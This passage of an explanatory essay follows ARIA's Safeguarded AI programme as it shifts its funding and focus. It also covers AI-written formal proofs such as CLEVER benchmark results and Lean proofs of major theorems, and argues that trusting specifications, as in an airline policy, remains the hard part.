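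The plan has since changed. In late 2025, the programme dropped a strand that would have paid a dedicated team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explains in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without it. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof instead. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects. Some earlier projects continue, including one on supply chains for medicines.

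Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right. Physical systems also remain among the programme's later goals. For now, most of the new work is on software, which is easiest to model accurately.

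### When proofs become cheap

For decades, the most practical objection to formal verification was the effort that proofs required. Ammann acknowledges that this effort has scaled badly with system size. The objection is much weaker now that AI systems can write proofs. When the CLEVER benchmark appeared, the best system completed one of its 161 problems from start to finish. By the same criterion, Claude completed 59 in Sosso and colleagues' audit. Its total rises to 151 of 157 if four infeasible problems are excluded and every specification that was a reasonable reading of the English is counted. These problems are short, single functions, so the results don't show how much effort it would take to verify a whole booking system.

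AI-written proofs in mathematics have become enormous. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro had passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The forecast was right, but it doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, which concerns models of the world.

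Nobody has to read 17 million lines, because the kernel checks them. People do have to read the statement, which is short:

$$\zeta(s)=0 \;\wedge\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\} \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers, has real part one half. Loeffler and Stoll had already published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and mathematicians have long agreed on what the hypothesis means.

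An airline's policy has no comparable agreed meaning. Somebody has to decide whether a passenger who boarded a flight that turned back has "flown" it, and no theorem prover can settle that. Ammann expects that, as proof becomes easier to produce in bulk, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Soteria's formal version of the airline policy has 24 formulas, few enough that several people could check them carefully by reading them independently and comparing them with the English.
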